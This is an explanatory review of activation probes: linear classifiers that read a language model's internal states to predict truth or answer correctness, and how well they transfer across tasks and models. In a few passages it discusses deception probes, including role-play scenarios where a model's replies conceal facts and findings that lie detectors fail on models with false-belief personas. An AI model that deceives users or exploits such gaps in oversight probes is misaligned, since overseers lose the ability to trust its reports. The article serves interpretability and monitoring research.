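# How well activation probes generalise, from factual recall to complex reasoning and from one language model to another

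## What an activation probe is and what it means for one to generalise

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and predicts something about the text the model is processing. It usually predicts whether the model's answer to a question is right, or whether a statement in the model's input is true. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes its internal state anyway.

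Researchers have built most of these probes from simple factual questions, often in a single model. A probe built this way may not work on arithmetic, on multi-step problems, or in another model. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) surveyed the earlier work and found no consensus. Some groups report encouraging transfer, others report that probes fail once the task changes, and several report mixed results.

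### The model's internal state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer uses a token's vector and the vectors at earlier positions to compute an update, which it adds to the token's vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token, and most probes use activations from the residual stream.

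Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examines, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A 20-token question therefore produces 640 activations of 4,096 numbers each. A probe normally uses only one of them, so whoever builds it has to pick a layer and a token. They usually pick the last token in the input. Information in these models flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole text.

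After the top layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Researchers can therefore measure the model's internal state before it has written any of its answer, and measure a new state after each token it writes.

### Linear probes

Activation probes come from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, to the output of each layer of a trained network. (Montavon and colleagues had started from a similar idea in 2011, using kernel methods.) They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, because probes take measurements without changing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error at naming the object in a picture fell almost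 steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Later layers can't add information about the picture, so the falling error shows that the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. A probe's score still measures how accessible information is to that probe at that point in the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how the method became a standard way to analyse language models, and the weaknesses that later studies found.

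A linear probe scores an activation by taking a weighted sum of its entries. The weights, one per entry, form a vector whose direction in activation space is called the probe direction.

The simplest way to get one needs only two averages. Ask the model a set of questions, record one activation per question, and check which answers are right. Average the activations for the questions it got right, average those for the questions it got wrong, and subtract:

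$$w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}}$$

To score a new activation $h$, subtract the midpoint $m$ of the two averages and project what is left onto the direction:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - m)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

This is the difference-of-means probe, in the version that Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use in *No Answer Needed*. The same direction is also called the mass-mean probe, for instance in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares probes for detecting deception.

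Suppose activations had only two entries, and the averages were (2, 1) for correct answers and (0, 1) for incorrect ones. Then $w$ = (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). Subtracting the midpoint from a new activation at (1.5, 3) gives (0.5, 2). The dot product of this difference with $w$ is 1 and the length of $w$ is 2, so the score is 0.5, on the "correct" side. The second entry of the new activation, 3, is far from both averages but doesn't affect the score, because the two classes have the same average there.

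Logistic regression is the other standard choice. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and searches for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that make the training labels most probable. With $y = +1$ for a correct answer and $y = -1$ for an incorrect one, each example contributes a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot h + b)})$, which is close to zero for a confident score on the right side and large for a confident score on the wrong side. Azizian and colleagues add a penalty on the squared length of $w$, to discourage extreme weights.

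The two methods can disagree. If random variation pushes both entries in the toy example up and down together, the difference of means still gives the second entry a weight of zero, but logistic regression can give it a negative weight and so cancel part of the noise in the first. This flexibility can also lead to overfitting. A linear classifier with more weights than training examples can generally fit any labels, even random ones. Poulis and colleagues train their arithmetic probes on 700 equations, with 4,096 weights to fit, so a score on the training examples would be uninformative. Every score discussed below comes from examples held out of training. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the difference of means to test whether one plain direction separates the two classes, and accepted that a more elaborate probe might predict better.

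### How to score a probe

Most of this literature reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, only the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and anything well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the examples backwards.

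AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. This makes it a good measure of whether a direction carries over, but a poor guide to whether the probe would work as a yes-or-no classifier, which also needs a cut-off. On Llama 3.3 70B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested a trivia-trained probe on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and got an AUROC of 0.835. When they also carried over the cut-off from trivia, the accuracy was 0.520, because the ranking was good but the cut-off was in the wrong place. A probe with its direction and cut-off both fitted to the sums reached an accuracy of 0.943.

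### Truth, correctness and deception

Papers on probes use similar words for three different labels.

Statement truth is whether a statement given to the model is true. Poulis and colleagues give the model sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Each sentence's label depends on facts about the world, so it is the same for every model.

Answer correctness is whether the model's own answer is right. Researchers label it by asking the model a question and comparing its answer with a reference, so the labels differ between models. The six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested correctly answered between 10.7% and 44.3% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. A question labelled "correct" for one of these models is often labelled "incorrect" for another.

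Deception means the model is misleading whoever it is talking to, and the label depends on how the researchers got it to do so.

It is easy to find cases where the labels differ. A model that makes an honest mistake gives an incorrect answer without deceiving anyone. A model that would ordinarily name Sydney as the capital of Australia might say Canberra when instructed to lie, which is deceptive but correct. A model can also process someone else's false sentence without producing an answer. A probe that predicts one label well may therefore have learned a different property that correlates with that label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which evaluates eight earlier probes, points out that the training data of some so-called deception probes effectively make them lie detectors, and that a truth probe fitted to bare factual statements can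 perform poorly in a chat setting. The terms in paper titles don't reliably identify the label. Poulis and colleagues, for example, use "truthfulness" and "correctness" interchangeably to mean the truth of statements.

When a probe predicts whether an answer is correct, it also matters when the activation is recorded. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues record it at the last token of the question, before the model has generated anything. Azizian and colleagues record it at the end of the answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies a small nonlinear probe during the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that many models write before they answer, to predict whether the attempt will succeed. Other experiments compare several points. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), for example, records activations at the end of the prompt, at the last token of the answer and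 at the first token after it.

Predicting correctness from the end of the question is a different problem from predicting it from the end of the answer. Models often choose their tokens partly at random, so they may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. At the end of the question, the activation is identical in both runs, so a probe there can at best predict how often the model succeeds. By the end of the answer, the activations differ, so a probe may be able to distinguish the correct run from the incorrect one.

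Attempts to predict a model's success from the question alone go back at least to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and trained it to predict the share that were right, which they called P(IK), for "probability that I know". They added an extra output to the model for this prediction and fine-tuned the entire model along with it. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so this was a forerunner of the correctness probe and not strictly an example of one. Their predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. With no further training, it reached 0.928 on plain arithmetic but only 0.624 on GSM8K.

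### What a claim of transfer needs

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Three kinds matter most here. The type of question may change, for example from recalling a fact to solving a word problem. The wording or format may change while the content stays the same, as when a sentence gains a "not" or moves into a chat. The model may also change, which raises a difficulty the other shifts don't, because a probe's weights refer to one model's coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072, so the weighted sum isn't defined without some translation between them. One such translation is an anchored representation, which describes an activation by its angles to a fixed set of example activations.

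To say how well a probe survives a shift takes three scores:

- The **in-distribution score** is the probe's score on unseen examples from the dataset it was trained on. Without a decent one there is nothing to transfer.
- The **transfer score** is its score on a dataset or model it was not trained on.
- The **target-trained score** is the score of a fresh probe, trained on the new dataset or model itself. It shows how much signal was there to find.

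Papers leave out the target-trained score more often than any other. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a poor transfer score means the activations contain no readable signal on the new task or the old probe misses a signal that is there.

The toy example shows both cases. The old probe has the direction (2, 0), so it responds only to the first entry. Suppose that on a new task the average is (1, 2) for correct answers and (1, 0) for incorrect ones. The old probe gives both averages a score of zero, but a new difference-of-means probe gets the direction (0, 2) and can separate the classes well. If both averages are instead (1, 1), the old probe again gives them a score of zero, but a new difference-of-means probe has no direction to find. The old probe's transfer scores look alike in these two cases, so distinguishing them requires training a new probe. In a third case, the average is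 (0, 1) for correct answers and (2, 1) for incorrect ones, and the old probe puts both averages on the wrong side.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) formalises this picture. In its example, a probe learns to tell squares from circles among red shapes and is then tested on blue ones. The probe transfers to the extent that the square-versus-circle direction is the same for both colours. If the two directions coincide, it transfers completely; if they are at right angles, it is useless; and if they are opposite, its answers are reversed. Reversed answers are easy to misread. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that when a truth probe fitted only on contexts where the model complies scores below chance where the model deceives, this alone does not show that the truth signal has disappeared.

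In real activations, a probe can miss a signal that a newly trained probe detects. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count over two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille"). It scored almost perfectly in distribution, but its AUROC on five-city versions was 0.57, barely above guessing. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. For equations with three operations, even a probe trained on those equations reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, so there was little signal for any transferred probe to detect.

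GSM8K looks like a mixture of both, because the trivia-trained probes missed some signal and even probes trained on GSM8K found only a weak one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.50 for the former and 0.65 to 0.67 for the latter. (They seem to have weighted the two classes equally, since otherwise calling every answer wrong would score above 0.85 in three of their six models.) A misplaced cut-off could explain the 0.50 by itself, but the trivia-trained probes also ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. Kadavath and colleagues never trained on GSM8K, so they have no target-trained score for it. But adding three other kinds of task to the trivia training data raised their GSM8K score from 0.624 to 0.752, so their model contained at least enough signal to reach the higher score.

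Calling the target-trained score an upper bound, as some papers do, overstates what it shows. A low score rules out only what that type of probe could have found at that layer and token with that many examples. Suppose correct answers land half the time at (0, 1) and half the time at (2, 1), while incorrect ones always land at (1, 1). No linear probe can separate them, but a probe that measures distance from (1, 1) can do so perfectly. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their models might represent truth nonlinearly or spread it over positions they did not examine.

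A high score can also mislead. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the worry that a large probe may learn the task itself, in which case its success reveals very little about the model. Even small probes can do better with the layers of an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. With language models, the text often provides a simpler explanation for a high score, because long or oddly worded questions may be harder. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* checks for this with a baseline that uses only word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer. A target-trained probe should have to beat a similar baseline before its score counts as evidence of a signal inside the model.

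## Training a probe on factual questions

Researchers trained many early truth probes on written statements that they could label true or false in advance, rather than on a model's own answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they started from a table of facts and made false sentences by swapping in values from other rows, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each sentence through two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the activation at the final word. Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers.

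Each test used a topic left out of the probe's training data. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing gives 50%. These scores slightly overstate the method's accuracy because they come from the best of five layers, picked after seeing the test results. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, possibly because the model's training text contains more about cities. The same kind of probe reached only 54% when its input came from BERT, an older text encoder, which suggests that the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true.

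Azaria and Mitchell guess that a model computes whether a sentence is true because this helps it predict what comes next. For example, a text that contains "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this a misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that this mechanism can work in a single-layer toy transformer. They trained it on text that groups true statements together and false statements together. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of later tokens.

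Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probe on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Even this early probe ranked new sentences better than it classified them. At the best layer, its AUROC was 0.76 but its accuracy was only 0.64, because it classified about 70% of the sentences as true when just under half were. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased the accuracy to 0.71.

### Why a "not" can reverse a probe

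In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's method and an earlier one that needs no truth labels, and concluded that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The experiments used LLaMA 30B, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, their summary on the forum LessWrong. The best-known failure is on negation. The probe had been trained only on affirmative sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth, but the probe's output didn't reverse. Levinstein and Herrmann inferred that the probe had learned some property that accompanies truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

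The short list of sentences that Azaria and Mitchell discuss one by one includes two negated ones, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, so they couldn't have exposed a probe that simply labelled every negated sentence false.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that a probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect close association. Such a probe would classify affirmative sentences correctly but get negated ones backwards, because "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence places Paris in France or denies it. Marks and Tegmark found a pattern in Llama-2-13B that fits this explanation. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are at right angles in somewhat later layers, and they line up later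 still.

Probes transferred better once their training data included opposites. Probes trained on sentences like "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were more than 95% accurate on sentences such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'" in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, although the training and test sentences shared neither topic nor template. Adding negated sentences to the training data about cities also helped, mostly on other negated sentences.

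Another possible explanation for these results is that the probes detect how probable the text is. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the two are anti-correlated, such as the negated translations (−0.89). So the truth probes must detect more than probability. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the truth probes could still be detecting what is commonly believed rather than what is true, because every statement in their curated data is uncontroversial.

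Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the negation problem into a simple equation. They approximate the activation for a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. $t_G$ is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. $t_P$ is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

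To see the effect, suppose activations have two entries, every average $\mu$ is zero, $t_G$ = (1, 0) and $t_P$ = (0, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements gets the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). Its weighted sums are:

| Statement | True? | Activation | Probe's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−1, −2) | −10 |
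| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The probe is perfect on affirmative statements. On negated ones it gives the false statement the higher score, so its AUROC is 0. Random variation would raise this AUROC towards 0.5, but not past it.

The general rule takes one more line. The affirmative probe's direction is $2(t_G + t_P)$, and the step from false to true among negated statements is $2(t_G - t_P)$. Their dot product is

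$$4\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

so everything depends on which vector is longer. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe reverses. If they are equally long, it guesses. If $t_G$ is longer, it transfers, though with a smaller gap between the classes. These three cases match the opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw as they moved up through the layers.

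Mixed training data helps because the $t_P$ terms in the equation cancel in the averages when there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. In the example, the direction becomes (2, 0) and the probe gets all four statements right.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction, $t_G$, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated forms. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. When they trained probes on both forms and tested them on a held-out topic, logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy, a difference-of-means probe reached 92.2%, and their own method, which combines $t_G$ with a correction for polarity, reached 93.9%.

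Training on a single topic can also stop a probe from generalising. When they removed both directions from the activations, true and false statements about cities could still be separated. But a probe trained on what was left, using affirmative and negated city statements, failed on other topics. A single-topic probe can thus draw on features that track truth only within its topic, so they balanced their training data over six topics. They also note that their analysis shows at least two truth dimensions, and that other kinds of statement might reveal more.

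They then tested the probes on the model's own replies in 26 role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. Their method classified 94% of the 104 unambiguous replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. This success may not generalise far, because many of the probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which Bürger co-wrote two years later, failed on models that had taken on personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

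Marks and Tegmark also compared types of linear probe by adding probe directions to a model's activations while it judged whether Spanish translations were true, and measuring how much its judgements changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In Llama-2-13B, logistic regression and difference-of-means probes trained on affirmative and negated city statements classified the translations about equally well, but the logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and the difference-of-means direction 0.85. It's hard to know how much to conclude from this, because a difference-of-means direction trained on the likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 on the same test despite being a poor truth classifier overall, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why.

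### From statements to the model's own answers

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues apply the difference of means to answer correctness instead. Their training data comes from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions such as "What is the collective name of the four holy books of the Hindu religion?" The procedure, which they repeated for six models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, goes as follows:

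1. Give the model three worked examples and a new question. Record the activations at the question's last token, before the model generates anything.
2. Let the model answer, always taking its most probable next token, and compare the answer with the reference. This gives the label. Because nothing is random, each question has one fixed label per model.
3. Choose a layer. On 10,000 TriviaQA questions set aside for this purpose, fit a probe at every second layer (every fourth in the two larger models) and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out questions.
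4. Split the remaining TriviaQA questions into five parts and fit the probe on four of them.
5. Test it on the fifth part, then on other datasets without refitting anything. Rotate the parts and average.

The chosen layers all lie near or past the middle of the model, from layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Three factual datasets were built for the transfer tests. The questions in Cities are about which country a place is in, those in Notable People are about a person's birth year, and those in Medals are about which country won a given Olympic event. Multiple-choice questions were left out because a lucky guess would count as a correct answer.

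They compared the probe with two baselines. The first, which they call an assessor, uses a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI embedding model, to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It is trained on the same TriviaQA labels as the probe but doesn't use the model's activations. The second baseline asks the model for its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over the six models, with a logistic regression as the assessor.

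| Test dataset | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 | 0.502–0.643 |
| Cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 | 0.500–0.758 |
| Notable People | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 | 0.499–0.637 |
| Medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 | 0.500–0.665 |

The probe clearly generalises to new factual questions. In five of the six models, it scores higher on Cities than on TriviaQA. These higher scores don't show that the probe works better on new data, because AUROC also depends on how far apart the easy and hard questions in a dataset are. A list of places that ranges from famous capitals to small towns may be easier to rank than a mix of trivia questions.

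As with the simple sums, the cut-off from TriviaQA transfers less well than the ranking. For Ministral 8B on Cities, the TriviaQA probe has an AUROC of 0.840 but an accuracy of 0.500, compared with an accuracy of 0.774 for a probe trained on Cities itself. Yes-or-no predictions on a new set of factual questions would require labelling some of them first, at least to reset the cut-off.

### How large is the advantage over the baselines?

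Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues overstate the probe's lead over the better baseline on Notable People and Medals. Their text puts the lead on Notable People at 10 to 22 points, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC, but their tabulated scores put it at 6 to 12. On Cities they understate the lead, reporting 5 to 18 points when the tabulated scores give 7 to 22. On Medals they write that the probe "remains the strongest method", by 4 to 15 points, but it scores below the assessor on Qwen 2.5 7B (0.586 against 0.622) and leads by less than one point on Mistral 7B. Its largest lead on Medals is about 10 points, on Llama 3.3 70B.

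On TriviaQA itself, the assessor beats the probe in five of the six models, by about five points. A more flexible assessor, built from decision trees, beats the probe in all six, by 3 to 11 points. So on the kind of question used for training, the text of a question predicts the model's success at least as well as one direction in its activations.

On Cities and Notable People, the probe beats both baselines in every model. The decision-tree assessor for Llama 3.1 8B falls from 0.896 on TriviaQA to 0.560 on Notable People, while the probe falls only from 0.804 to 0.722. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations hold a transferable signal about the model's own competence that is absent from the question's text.

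That conclusion seems a bit too quick, because the probe and the assessor differ in both their inputs and the kind of classifier they use. A difference of means has little freedom to fit the quirks of TriviaQA. A logistic regression with 3,072 weights has much more, and a hundred decision trees have more still. A difference-of-means assessor trained on the same text embeddings would show how much of the gap comes from the activations, but the paper doesn't report one.

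Stated confidence may also be a weaker baseline than it looks. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence scores within 0.002 of 0.5 on all four factual datasets, about what a model would get by giving the same percentage every time. Each model answered only one wording of the confidence question, so the low scores may partly reflect the prompt.

The probe works reasonably well when trained on only 160 TriviaQA questions, and with 2,560 it matches a probe trained on the full set of more than 48,000. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues see this as support for the idea that the model represents correctness along a single direction. The result shows that the two class averages are far enough apart to estimate from a small sample, but it can't rule out an additional nonlinear signal. The 160 questions also don't include the 10,000 labelled questions used to choose the layer.

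### Confidence or familiarity

Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These replies score even lower than wrong answers do. The labels can't explain the difference, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had labelled both groups as incorrect. They therefore suggest that the direction measures the model's confidence, and that the model declines to answer when its confidence is very low.

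The probe may simply be detecting how familiar a name is, which would explain the paper's examples about as well. Familiarity would predict correctness fairly well, because training data contains more text about famous people. Among the people in Notable People whose birth year Mistral 7B gave correctly, those with the highest scores include Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Those with the lowest include Jim Carter, a British actor, and David Keith, an American film-maker.

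The two readings can predict different scores when a name is familiar to the model but it can't recall the fact. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers is about A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose birth Mistral dated to 1892, ten years late. A probe that measures familiarity would score this question highly, but so would one that measures confidence if Mistral's confidence in the wrong date was high, so a single case can't decide between them. A better test would use many questions about equally famous people and compare the probe's scores on facts the model can recall with its scores on facts it can't.

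Other studies give some support to the familiarity explanation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions inside Gemma and Llama models that indicate whether the model recognises the person or thing in a question. Shifting a chat model's activations along these directions made it refuse questions or invent answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues more generally that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If so, a probe trained on trivia should work best where success depends on recognising a name. It would have less signal to use where the model has to reason, and the trivia-trained probes do perform close to chance on grade-school word problems.

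### From simple statements to exam and trivia questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, connected the two lines of work by training probes on statements and testing them on questions. They trained the probes on the simple statements that Bürger and colleagues assembled, and ran most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared four types of probe: a difference of means, logistic regression, a small neural network, and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes.

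They first checked that the truth signal comes from what the model has learned. On statements about animals, all four probes had an AUROC of 1.0, but this fell to between 0.50 and 0.58 when they replaced the model's weights with random ones.

Bao and colleagues then returned to negation and disagreed with Levinstein and Herrmann about why probes fail on it. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but for none in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the more capable models, the type of probe made almost no difference. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, not the probing method. This is compatible with the two-direction account if the general direction is longer, relative to the polarity-sensitive one, in more capable models. Their standard for success is lenient, however, because they count any AUROC above 0.5 as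 generalisation. Such a score shows that a probe ranks true statements above false ones more often than the reverse, but not that it is accurate enough to be useful.

By the same standard, all four probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". Scores were noticeably lower for "or" on three of the six topics, possibly because a true "or" statement can contain a false half. "Malacca is in Malaysia or in Vietnam" is true, but the model's activations at the end of the sentence may still reflect the false claim about Vietnam.

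Bao and colleagues tested their probes on TriviaQA and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They gave the model a question and an answer, then read the activation at the end of the answer. Their TriviaQA scores therefore aren't comparable with those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probe reads an activation from before any answer. The probes trained on statements worked on both datasets, and generally ranked answers better when the prompt included worked examples. On MMLU, the results hardly changed whether those examples were all correct or mostly wrong, so the probes seem to respond to the final answer rather than to everything true or false in the prompt.

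In a small practical test, Llama-3.1-8B generated 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55.3% of them were right. The support vector machine accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of the accepted ones were right. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and about 7% of the right ones. This is a real improvement for a probe trained only on simple statements, but the probe still accepted most of the wrong answers.

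Bao and colleagues trained a second set of probes on 70% of their MMLU data and tested them on the rest. Surprisingly, these probes generally had a lower AUROC than the ones trained on simple statements. So in this case, the score of probes trained on the target dataset is not an upper bound on how well other probes transfer to it.

The amount of data may be part of the reason. Bao and colleagues drew 50 questions per subject and paired each with one right and one wrong answer, so 70% of the data is about 4,000 examples, slightly fewer than the weights logistic regression has to fit. There are about 6,300 simple statements, going by Bürger and colleagues' counts. The labels probably matter as well. The model can correctly judge whether Paris is in France, so the label on that statement nearly always matches something in the activations. When the model can't answer an MMLU question, the label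 still marks the right option, but it is close to random relative to the activations. A probe may therefore learn more from clean examples of another task than from noisy examples of the task it is meant for. Bao and colleagues ran this comparison on a single model.

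## From factual recall to arithmetic and multi-step problems

Probes trained on trivia predict fairly well whether a model will answer other factual questions correctly, but they barely work on GSM8K, whose word problems can each take several calculations. Across the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the probe's AUROC on GSM8K ranges from 0.499 to 0.601. Training on more trivia questions doesn't help, as the score levels off well before the training data runs out. Neither baseline does much better. The assessor, which predicts success from the question's text, scores between 0.558 and 0.598, and the models' stated confidence scores between 0.503 and 0.598.

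Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that "the correctness signal does not transfer to arithmetic-reasoning tasks". However, their probe does well on plain arithmetic, with an AUROC between 0.782 and 0.858, and in five of the six models it scores higher there than on trivia. The presence of numbers therefore can't explain the failure, which counts against the idea that being right about facts and being right about numbers lie along different directions. The fine-tuned predictor of Kadavath and colleagues showed the same split between plain arithmetic and arithmetic reasoning.

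The table gives the trivia-trained probe's AUROC on each maths dataset, both at its usual layer, where it does best on trivia, and at the layer where it does best on that dataset.

| Model | Arithmetic, usual layer | Arithmetic, best layer | GSM8K, usual layer | GSM8K, best layer | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.858 | 0.901 | 0.534 | 0.548 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.835 | 0.979 | 0.499 | 0.625 | 36.3% |
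| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.837 | 0.875 | 0.601 | 0.678 | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.847 | 0.963 | 0.552 | 0.642 | 44.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.782 | 0.915 | 0.579 | 0.592 | 10.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.844 | 0.859 | 0.578 | 0.637 | 14.8% |

The best-layer scores appear to come from directions still trained on trivia. They are somewhat inflated, because the best layer is chosen using labels from the test dataset, but they still show that the choice of layer explains part of the failure. In Llama 3.3 70B, the usual layer is 76 of 80, where the probe performs at chance on GSM8K. At layer 32 it reaches 0.625, and its arithmetic score rises to 0.979. In Ministral 8B, the best layer for GSM8K is layer 2 of 36. The model can have done very little work on the problem by then, so the probe is presumably responding to something superficial, such as the wording. No layer in any of the models scores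 above 0.68 on GSM8K.

The good arithmetic scores may partly reflect how much the questions vary in difficulty. The prompt's examples include 927 plus 855 and 531 times 955, and a model of this size is presumably much more likely to get the multiplication wrong. A probe that responds to difficulty would rank such a mixture well. GSM8K problems look more alike, since most are short stories with a few small numbers, and whether the model solves one may depend on a detail.

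On arithmetic, the probe beats the baselines by a large margin in five models but not in Llama 3.3 70B, where the model's stated confidence scores 0.913 and beats the probe. The trivia-trained assessor scores between 0.337 and 0.528, so for most models it ranks arithmetic questions worse than chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that the probe leads the better baseline by 28 to 39 points, but their tabulated scores give a lead of 16 to 35 points in the five models and a deficit of 8 in Llama 3.3 70B. They also found that the arithmetic score needs the most training data to level off, and suggest this is because arithmetic errors are varied and take many examples to average out. That explanation doesn't fit the experiment, because the training examples are all trivia questions and contain no arithmetic errors.

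### Word problems without written working

The GSM8K prompt, which matters a great deal here, requires a boxed integer and includes three solved examples that show only the final number. One problem is to find how many flowers are in a garden with 10 yellow flowers, 80% more purple ones, and a quarter as many green flowers as yellow and purple combined. Solving it takes four calculations (18 purple, 28 yellow and purple, 7 green, 35 in total), but the example answer contains only the 35.

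A model that follows this pattern has to solve the problem without writing anything down. Even DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, which its developers trained to reason in writing, solved only 44.3% of the problems with the same prompt. The smaller 7B version solved 88.4% when *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) let it write up to 32,768 tokens and took the most common of five answers. So the low GSM8K scores show that trivia-trained probes can't predict whether a model will solve a word problem without writing out its reasoning. The scores are much weaker evidence about models that work through the problem first.

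Even with this prompt, probes trained on GSM8K itself did better than the trivia-trained ones, so there was a modest signal to detect. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe AUROC as decent for every dataset when probes were trained and tested on the same one, though often lowest for Medals.

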